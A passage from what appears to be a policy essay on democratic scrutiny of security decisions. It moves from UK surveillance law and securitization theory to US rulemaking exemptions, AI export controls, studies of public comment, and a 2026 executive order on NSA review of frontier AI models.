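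Vermeule accepts that executives usually gain power in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would choose to give them. Three episodes cannot settle that question in general. The opening demand for 90 days may also have made 28 look moderate, although 28 was double the previous limit. Still, the 2006 act shows that MPs can reduce what a government demands when they have a specific proposal and a number to debate. For section 94, they had neither until 2015.

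The British record as a whole supports a narrower version of the claim that parliaments rarely contest routine security decisions. MPs contest security policy, sometimes successfully, when they know that a decision exists, but they are much weaker when a broad statute lets officials make the important choices out of sight. The University of Lincoln's (2019) study of Parliament and intelligence since 1994 covered some of the evidence needed to test this further. Besides the ISC's reports, it examined parliamentary questions and the work of other committees, where an individual MP might notice a technical decision that would go unnoticed in a large debate.

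### When may a democracy restrict debate?

The British cases show when Parliament was excluded from a decision or rushed through one, but not whether that was wrong. Nobody expects police to consult the public before raiding a bomb factory, and a government that revealed every surveillance method would help the people it was watching.

Political theorists have proposed a test for deciding when a government may suspend some of the usual democratic standards, such as transparency and public scrutiny. The philosopher Henry Shue called a right *basic* if people cannot enjoy their other rights without it, and the theorists argue that security can be a basic interest in the same sense. On this view, protecting security sometimes protects democracy as well, since a country under attack may be unable to hold elections or carry out what voters decide. To pass the test, a policy must meet all three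 of its conditions.

1. **The threat is basic.** It must be pressing, and grave enough to undermine the state's ability to serve its citizens. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would qualify.
2. **The limits are proportionate.** The measure must clearly address the threat and do less damage to democratic standards than the alternatives. The government must also admit that it is restricting those standards, and say for how long.
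3. **The justification is public.** Citizens must be able to examine credible evidence of the threat. In an emergency this may come afterwards.

Section 94 does badly on these conditions, even if the data was as useful as Anderson found. Terrorism can threaten lives without threatening the state's ability to function, so it is doubtful that the first condition was met. On the second, ministers set no public time limit and did not admit that they were restricting anything. On the third, they kept the practice secret and published no evidence for it. The agencies might well have been able to justify bulk collection in 1998, but the government never had to justify it.

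The test works best for short emergencies. Once a missile crisis ends, historians and voters can judge what the government did. The risk that criminals will use AI models for hacking has no obvious end, so a promise to explain everything afterwards is worth little. For lasting threats, the theorists accept continued secrecy on particular matters only if the state creates institutions, such as special tribunals or parliamentary committees, that can examine the secrets on the public's behalf. A classified threshold for AI models could therefore be legitimate, but officials would still owe the public evidence of the danger, and someone outside the agency would need to see what stays secret.

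Rita Floyd, a scholar of security ethics, asks when securitization is morally right. In a 2011 article she set three criteria. First, the threat must be objectively existential, so a leader's word is not enough. Second, whatever the measures protect must deserve protection, which she judges by whether it serves human well-being, so a dictator's hold on office would not qualify. Third, the response must be appropriate to the threat. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) develops these criteria into a theory of just securitization, modelled on the just war tradition. The theory covers when an actor may begin to securitize an issue, how to behave while doing so, and when to stop.

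Floyd's 2011 criteria require neither a vote nor a debate, so a secret programme could in principle satisfy them. Applying them also depends on someone being able to establish whether a threat is real. Many scholars of securitization doubt that this is possible, because they think no observer can judge neutrally. That objection is weaker for some threats. For example, testers can measure whether an AI model writes working malware, even if people will reasonably disagree about how much danger it adds. Floyd's attention to when security measures should end is especially useful for routine security work, since officials may never get an obvious occasion to ask whether a control is still needed.

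Paul Roe, who also studied the Iraq vote, defends securitized politics more directly in *Is Securitization a 'Negative' Concept?* (2012). Critics call such politics undemocratic because leaders rush decisions through and treat opponents as obstacles. Roe answers that even when decisions are made quickly, legislators can still question an emergency measure before they vote and examine it more carefully later. He also denies that securitization must divide people into friends and enemies.

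The defeat of 90-day detention supports Roe, though the single sitting of 1974 shows that such scrutiny can be minimal. But his defence depends on the government telling legislators what it wants to do, so it doesn't apply to the directions under section 94, which Parliament had no chance to debate.

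## How does public rulemaking work, and when are security decisions exempt from it?

British ministers could keep the section 94 programme secret because the law let them withhold every direction from Parliament. Most American agencies, by contrast, cannot make a valid rule without publishing it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) generally requires an agency to publish a draft rule, consider objections and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. But Congress wrote exceptions into the Act and added others later, and most AI security decisions fit at least one of them.

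### From proposal to final rule

Agencies ordinarily make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which begins with a notice in the Federal Register. Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the notice to give the agency's legal authority, the substance of the proposed rule and how the public can take part. The agency also opens a public file called a docket, now usually on regulations.gov, where anyone may submit comments.

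The BIS reporting proposal of September 2024 shows how much an outsider can learn at this stage. Besides the threshold for training a model, the Federal Register notice included one for computing clusters (groups of linked machines), set at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. BIS planned to ask companies how they protected their models, who held the weights (the numerical parameters that a model learns in training) and what they had found in tests for dangerous abilities. A company that finished its large projects would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies had to report.

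These details gave people specific points to dispute. A company could complain that quarterly reports were too frequent, or a biologist could ask why BIS had left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. Companies with trade secrets could file a confidential comment alongside a public version. BIS also asked how it should store the information companies would report, which it described as extremely sensitive.

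After the comment period, an agency that wants to go ahead publishes a final rule and explains its basis and purpose. Courts expect it to answer the significant objections. Section 553 lets people object to a proposed rule but doesn't oblige the agency to finish it. BIS never finalised the reporting proposal, so it never had to answer the comments.

The government also did not need the rule to start collecting information, because the Defense Production Act lets it do so "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The proposal would have made the single survey of January 2024 a recurring requirement, and it gave outsiders their first formal chance to comment on the questions.

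A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Under title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, an agency can shorten that delay if the rule eases a restriction or the agency explains why it cannot wait. Anyone can petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule.

People harmed by the rule can then sue. A court can set the rule aside if the agency skipped a required step, exceeded its powers or acted in a way that was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges check whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and gave reasons that fit the evidence it had at the time, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. A comment in the docket can matter later, even if officials disliked it, because the agency may lose in court for ignoring it. The evidence on how often comments change rules is mixed.

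Congress can also overturn new rules. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to both houses before they take effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove a rule. If a disapproval resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. But the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto, so the rules most at risk are those issued by a previous administration.

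### Ways around the procedure

Agencies can avoid part or all of this in several ways. Quotations in the table below are from the APA, except those on export controls, which are from the *Administrative procedure* section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as codified in the U.S. Code.

| Way out | Legal basis | Comment period | Court review under the APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and foreign affairs | Section 553 does not cover "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States" | Removed | Kept |
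| Good cause | The agency finds comment "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" | Removed | Kept |
| Guidance | Section 553 exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" | Removed | Only if the guidance has legal consequences |
| Voluntary programmes | No binding rule exists | Never applied | Rarely available |
| Acts of the president | The APA covers agencies, and the president is not one | Removed | Removed for the president's own act |
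| Export controls | Functions "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 | Removed | Removed |

An agency could invoke the exemption for military and foreign affairs even for a rule that is entirely public. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how agencies make decisions, recommended limiting the exemption to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret. Congress has not changed the wording. Under the ACUS version, a classified hacking threshold might still qualify, but an agency would have to take comments on any binding, unclassified rules around it, such as deadlines or appeals.

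Good cause is easiest to defend in an emergency. An aviation regulator that finds cracks in a common aircraft part can't reasonably wait two months for public comments. The agency must state its finding of good cause and its reasons in the rule, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) explains, and a judge can reject them. ACUS (1983) suggested a compromise for such cases, in which the agency issues an interim rule at once, then takes comments and amends it. Agencies now often issue similar rules, called "interim final rules". But officials then read the objections after they have committed themselves, and sometimes after companies have spent money complying.

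Guidance can change what companies do even though it formally binds nobody. A court will usually review it only if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A voluntary programme is even harder to challenge in court. If an AI developer agrees to let officials test a model before release, a rival or a member of the public has no binding decision to challenge, even if every large developer feels it has to agree.

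The exemption for the president comes from a 1992 Supreme Court decision. President Trump therefore did not have to publish a draft of Executive Order 14409, and nobody can use the APA to sue him over it, although a court may hear constitutional claims. Agencies that carry out an order may not share this exemption. GAO distinguishes an agency that is a "mere conduit for presidential action" from one using its own powers, whose decisions remain agency decisions even if the president asked for them.

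### The export control exemption

The export control exemption matters most for AI because it covers decisions that bind companies and removes both the comment period and ordinary court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement with immediate effect, and an exporter cannot ask a judge to strike it down as arbitrary.

The exemption long predates the current concern about AI. In 1991 the National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department's actions from the APA's provisions on court review. The act's section in the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), also stated that Congress intended export controls to appear "in proposed form with meaningful opportunity for public comment"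 whenever practicable. The equivalent section of the 2018 act has the exemption but not the statement of intent. However, another section requires a comment period when officials identify emerging technologies to control.

BIS has a serious reason for sometimes acting without warning. If it proposes a control on a new device and waits two months, exporters can ship the device in the meantime. Arent Fox, a law firm, describes a category of controls for emerging technologies that BIS decided never to publish as proposals because it thought advance notice would probably harm national security. BIS's technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, would still review the drafts. Arent Fox thought this was the only way for industry to comment before a control appeared. Some companies could therefore influence a control before legislators or the public knew about it, as one would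 expect from the argument about routine security work.

The reason for skipping public notice is stronger for some export rules than for others. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces a new limit on chip exports in advance, exporters can rush out shipments before it takes effect. Advance notice does less harm when BIS changes the form for reporting a sale or loosens a control. The statute still exempts all of these decisions from public rulemaking requirements.

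Some checks remain. Before amending the export regulations, the president must notify two congressional committees and explain the amendment's purpose. A private letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so this duty apparently doesn't cover it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA, section 552) is not among the exempted sections, so people can still request government records, though other exceptions protect much of what companies submit. Companies can also appeal some decisions within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Interactive EAR*, the bureau's online edition of the export regulations, has procedures for these appeals and for protecting national security information when a case does reach a court.

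Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, but these are difficult to win. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had placed on a trade blacklist, was unlikely to succeed. An exporter who could have won an ordinary APA case by showing that officials overlooked an obvious problem will probably lose under this stricter standard.

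### The AI Diffusion Rule

The exemption's effects are easiest to see in the largest AI rule BIS has issued. In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights). BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

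Nobody outside government had a formal chance to object before the rule became law. However, companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The docket lists 67 comments, which BIS could have used to revise the rule before most of its requirements took effect.

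Instead, on 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The department called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The same day, BIS issued three guidance documents on matters such as the use of American chips to train AI models and the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). That left companies with an unenforced rule that was still law and new guidance that had not gone through public comment.

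Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule that Congress should have received. The Commerce Department said it was not, because it was only an initial step towards repeal and told the public how officials would use their discretion. In May 2026 GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and that the department should have sent it to Congress. GAO found that the policy was final, applied to everyone and concerned future conduct, and that the department had not put it through a draft or comment process.

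The Commerce Department had compared its decision on the Diffusion Rule to earlier enforcement choices, such as a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO rejected the comparison because immigration law had stayed the same under that policy, whereas the Diffusion Rule's licensing duties had stopped operating in practice. The Commerce Department had also predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which weakened its case because such an impact is hard to reconcile with a purely internal matter.

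The decision shows that Congress can overturn an export rule that no judge could review for arbitrariness, because the export control exemption does not cover the Congressional Review Act. But GAO can't force a department to submit a rule, and the Act excludes rules of "particular applicability", which GAO describes as rules addressed to an identified entity and based on its circumstances. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter restricting Anthropic's models probably falls under this exclusion.

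The announcement also left the companies it was supposed to help with legal uncertainty that a proper repeal would have removed. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised clients that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress. Since the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law, a company that relied on the press release risked later enforcement.

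*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March. The post's writer couldn't tell why. This review happens before publication, so the public had no text to comment on.

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after the press release, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This was another interim final rule that took effect on publication, with public comment afterwards. Under the same rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under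 a US arms embargo. They also need one for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights but kept two other parts of it, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a rule on foreign-made products. The public can comment on the interim rule until 19 January 2027. But data centres that already serve the restricted customers have only 90 days from publication to obtain a licence, so they must start preparing applications before BIS can have considered all the objections.

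The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, but comments on the rule go to BIS. This is close to what Bovens called the problem of many hands. If a company shows that the 90-day deadline is unworkable, BIS must address the comment but may not be free to change the policy. A congressional committee that summons the bureau's head may also be questioning the wrong person.

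Two administrations with opposite views of the Diffusion Rule thus chose the same procedure. Both gave reasons in public, and the law probably didn't require either to take comments. Neither met the test of letting people object beforehand. The rule could be reversed, but a new president did it, rather than a court or Congress.

### Civilian agencies skip comments too

Agencies also skip public comment for reasons other than security. GAO estimated in 2012 that agencies issued about 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. Many of these rules were uncontroversial or urgent, and the figures include many agencies with no security mission.

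The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) explains that an agency normally must take a new round of public comments before repealing a final rule. New presidents often find this frustrating. Some have ordered a moratorium on their predecessor's regulations, and agencies have often used the good cause exception to put it into effect without taking comments.

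In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to look for regulations that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions, and to repeal them without public comment where good cause allowed. He argued that keeping an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that public comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

The argument for repealing a rule without public comment is convincing if the Supreme Court has already struck down a regulation of the same kind. But lawyers usually disagree about how far a ruling extends, and a comment period lets them tell the agency that it has misread one. Courts have traditionally interpreted the good cause exception narrowly, and a president can't widen it by memorandum. An agency that repeals a rule without comment must still persuade a judge that its particular reasons are good enough.

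Smaller repeals can be harmless. In January 2026 one department used good cause to delete expired reporting requirements and old estimates, which it called clutter in the Federal Register and considered uncontroversial. The Department of Health and Human Services made a more important change in 2025, when it dropped its long-standing policy of taking comments on certain rules that the APA exempts. GAO found that this took away a right to comment that people could have enforced in court.

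Civilian agencies may skip public comment nearly as readily as security agencies do. The main difference between them and BIS is that they have to justify skipping it to courts that can strike down their rules. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim final rule that let the engine maker Navistar sell engines exceeding an emissions limit if it paid a penalty. Rival manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule because the agency had no good cause for skipping public comment. A chip company could not have brought that claim against the Diffusion Rule or its replacement.

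BIS's conduct only partly supports the prediction that security agencies explain and consult less than civilian ones. BIS published long explanations when it did not have to and invited comments on both interim rules. The effect of the security exemption is clearer in what happens after an agency skips a required step.

### CAISI never made rules

CAISI has never had the power to issue binding rules, so the APA never gave the public a right to comment on its test methods or its judgements about particular models. The June 2026 order that gave the NSA the decision on covered frontier models therefore did not remove a legal right to comment.

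In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, voluntarily asked for comments on draft guidance about how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models (NIST, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*). Experts could point out mistakes, and the institute had good reason to listen because it depended on developers to follow the guidance. But if it had ignored every comment, the commenters would have had little basis to sue, because the guidance wasn't binding.

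Moving testing from CAISI to the NSA can therefore make decisions more secret without removing a right to comment. Congress has never created a regulator for frontier models, so critics who compare the NSA's classified threshold with notice-and-comment rulemaking are comparing it with a hypothetical alternative. The closest the government came was the 2024 reporting proposal, which would have let BIS collect information but not decide which models were too dangerous to release.

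## How much influence does public comment give citizens?

If Congress ever creates a civilian regulator for frontier models, the regulator will probably have to publish its draft rules for public comment. That would give citizens a say only to the extent that officials change the drafts in response to comments. The evidence on whether officials do this is mixed, and much of it is discouraging.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier research had found little sign of such an advantage, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026).

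Part of the explanation may be that few other people take part. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials, while groups representing the people the rules protect filed only a few general comments. This summary comes from an essay in The Regulatory Review, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, which argues the position stated in its title.

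### Do agencies change their drafts?

Newer studies use AI models to compare more drafts, comments and final rules than a team of readers could manage. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They split the rules into single provisions and the comments into single claims, then looked for matches between them. When a comment matched a provision that the agency had modified, the final text used the commenter's wording about 11% of the time and took up the substance in the agency's own words another 12% of the time. For provisions that the agency had added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

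Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, extracted 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines, exemptions and reporting duties, from draft EPA rules and checked what became of each. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. But the gap shrank when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, and could then have been due to chance. The EPA also revised obligations that commenters supported about as often as those they opposed.

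These results conflict less than they seem to. Spangher and colleagues calculated their percentages only for comments on text that had changed, and they could link only 18% of all comments to any agency response. In Fan and Yao's data, fewer than 2% of the obligations that the EPA revised had five or more commenters. Officials evidently changed most of their drafts for reasons other than public comment, which may include White House review, lawsuits and their own second thoughts.

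Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments only to reject them, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love explains this as a way to build a record that will survive in court.

Fan and Yao's data also bears on the claim that routine security decisions get less debate than equally technical decisions elsewhere. They found comments on only 684 of the 12,243 obligations, or under 6%. They will have missed some, because more than half of EPA comments exist only as attachments, which organizations favour, and they recovered the text of only 1,634. Even so, most details of a pollution rule probably become law without any outsider disputing them. But outsiders can read those details and object, which they can't do with a classified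 threshold.

### Form letters, fakes and AI

Many people comment by signing a letter that a campaign group wrote. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that comments published on the government website regulations.gov rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Much of the growth came from a few rules that drew huge organized responses.

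The law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and the EPA apparently gives the number little weight. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla et al., 2019) examined more than 1,000 campaigns of identical or nearly identical letters in EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2016. The agency responded to the campaigns to a limited degree in its procedure, but not in the substance of its rules. This is defensible, since counting every copy would reward whichever side could pay for the bigger campaign. But it gives very little influence to people who have an opinion and no technical argument.

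It also limits the damage from fraud. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). Marketing firms hired by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, though investigators found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021). A college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million (The Daily Beast, *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). The FCC's chairman already favoured repeal, so the fakes may not have changed the outcome.

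Until September 2026, people could inflate comment counts on regulations.gov without writing fake comments. Anyone who attached a file could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had written that a proposed rule on federal grants received 500,000 comments, when the true number was about 164,000.

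Fake comments may do more harm where elected politicians make the decision. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality regulator, which includes elected officials, voted 7–5 against proposed clean-heat rules after receiving more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing them, according to Canary Media. A consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver the emails. The regulator contacted about 175 people named as senders to ask whether they had written the comments. Planning Magazine reports that five replied and three said they had not. Five replies are too few to establish how many comments were fake, and they don't show whether the comments swayed the vote.

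AI makes such campaigns harder to spot because every letter can be different. Technical proceedings seem to have drawn few AI-written comments so far. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* tested 144 comments from two FCC proceedings with a detector, which classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. But the commenters were mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations, and a campaign has more to gain from sending many comments when the press is following the dispute.

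AI could also help people who can't afford a lawyer. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants found it easier to write a mock comment with a language model, and reviewers rated these comments more highly whatever the writer's education. The participants did not report understanding the proposal any better.

People who let a model choose their arguments may leave out points they would have made themselves. Spangher and colleagues had models comment on 558 real rulemakings, and human commenters had made only 18–30% of the points the models raised. About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of the human claims. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

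### Who answered on the AI Action Plan?

On 6 February 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. It had received 10,068 responses by the 15 March deadline. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank IFP, attributes 9,313 of them to individuals. About 95% of those concerned copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists.

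The White House published the plan on 23 July without mentioning copyright. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 submissions from organizations. The plan included common requests for AI education, energy and data centres, but left out the federal privacy law and the guardrails on high-risk uses that many organizations wanted. On export controls and the Defense Department's role, it went further than the commenters had. The overlap is weak evidence of influence because the administration was already promoting data centres before the plan came out. The White House had no duty to explain why it ignored the largest group of commenters, because the plan was advisory and not a rule.

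Even deciding which responses were serious required judgement. IFP, using AI, classed over 90% of the individual responses as extremely short and non-substantive. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, also used AI on the same 10,068 responses, but discarded only 485 for lacking meaningful policy input. An illustrator who writes one sentence asking that companies get her permission before training on her work gives no evidence, but she makes a clear policy request. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to analyse comments, so whether an official reads hers could depend on how someone configured the software.

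Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses filed more comments than any other group, but universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Companies may not need the citations, since they can also lobby officials directly.

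### What a comment secures when it changes nothing

An agency that rejects a comment may still have to answer it. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated this requirement as part of checking whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it about a decade ago as a procedural duty under the APA itself. The agencies in Love's study may have cited comments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but doing so required them to give written reasons that a judge could test. Wagner and colleagues point out that commenters can also file studies and data in the public record and rely on them later in court.

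Publishing a draft also warns the people it will affect. British phone users had no such warning about section 94. Publication can also bring press coverage to a dull rule. Marcum and Paine note that earlier versions of the federal grants rule had drawn few comments. The 2026 draft, which in their view would have put political influence above peer review in awarding research money, received more than 164,000 comments and extensive press coverage.

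Members of Congress also comment on draft rules. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied their comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2010 to 2022 and found that the agency responded more to well-made comments than to powerful members such as committee chairs. So a legislator without a seat on an intelligence committee could still have some influence over a public AI rule. This won't necessarily help ordinary citizens, because members of Congress side disproportionately with business-led coalitions, according to Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*.

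### Is it too slow for AI?

Rulemaking can take years. GAO found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, with individual standards taking from 15 months to 19 years. That agency is unusually slow, and the comment period is often a small part of the delay. BIS, for example, allowed about a month for comments on its 2024 reporting proposal. Officials spend much of the rest of the rulemaking process gathering evidence, answering objections and getting White House approval.

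If a developer releases a new model every four months, it will release six during a two-year rulemaking. A rule about one particular model would be useless by the time it took effect, but a rule on how officials test models, how long a review may last and who can appeal would still apply to new models. Numerical thresholds would become outdated sooner than these procedural rules, since developers may find ways to get the same abilities from less computation. For emergencies, an AI regulator could set standards through rulemaking and then apply them case by case, as civilian agencies generally do with unsafe aircraft parts.

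### How the procedure does on the five tests

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is strongest in requiring agencies to have legal authority and publish their reasons, both of which courts can enforce. Anyone may object before a rule is final, but this mostly benefits organizations that can pay someone to find the clause that matters to them. The Trump administration has also curtailed public comment in ways that *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) calls "broad and novel".

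Public comment gives outsiders partial independent access to the evidence. They can read the studies in the docket, but they usually can't attend the private meetings, and for AI much of the evidence would belong to companies. Even under its 2024 proposal, BIS promised to keep developers' answers confidential, so the public would have seen the questions but not the test results. Outsiders can get a rule overturned in court, as engine makers did with the EPA's interim rule, but a lawsuit costs far more than a comment.

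## What happened when the NSA was asked to decide which AI models need review?

Executive Order 14409 was written without public comment, and the White House could draft it in private and choose who saw it. A draft leaked in May 2026, but the objection that stopped that draft was made by phone.

### The cancelled signing

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned him that morning without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly told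 him that some in the industry feared voluntary review would become licensing.

But days earlier, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged Trump to require testing of advanced models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes from the May draft. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. The Commerce Secretary was also added to the list of officials to consult.

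Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if the releases were evenly spaced, officials would be examining about six models at once under a 90-day review and about two under a 30-day review. The cut to 30 days also gave testers a third of the time with each model, and the Congressional Research Service later warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks. The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days.

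### The text of the order

Section 3 of the White House order gave three departments 60 days to build the classified hacking benchmark and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The departments were the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency). The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA and two White House advisers. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models, or both. Hickok reads it as giving the director the final say on each model.

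The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could use it to ask whether a model it was still building would count as covered, give the government early access to the model, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would try it next.

The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, not when it goes on sale. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. For a bank outside the group, this second wait could matter more than the 30 days, because the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before the bank can.

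Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licence or permit, and under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidents put a clause nearly identical to 5(c) in most executive orders, so its inclusion isn't evidence of any special intention. But it means that a developer could not sue to enforce the order's own limits, such as the 30 days.

The order also lacks an appeal against a designation, a deadline for the NSA director's decision and a procedure for removing a model from the category once its abilities have become commonplace. Hickok points out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service observed that this left it unclear who would pay for some of the work.

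The order rests on the president's general authority and names no particular statute. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order depends on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid accountability in the courts. But a president doesn't need a statute to ask companies to cooperate voluntarily, so the legal basis becomes a serious problem only if companies can't really refuse.

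### Pressure before the framework existed

The first evidence on that point came in June, before the framework existed. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to wider access.

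The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the same day, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory preapproval. OpenAI's case is better evidence for this than Anthropic's, because OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked even though no agency is known to have issued it a binding order. "Compulsory" may be slightly too strong, though, since OpenAI was free to complain in public and expected the restriction to be temporary. Axios' *AI+ Government*, a newsletter from that month, more cautiously describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

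In June, CAISI was also reportedly told to stop publishing its model assessments, which Hickok calls censorship of a civilian body whose work is supposed to be public. The order made this pause matter more, because the NSA's results would be classified and CAISI's reports were the obvious public source to compare them with.

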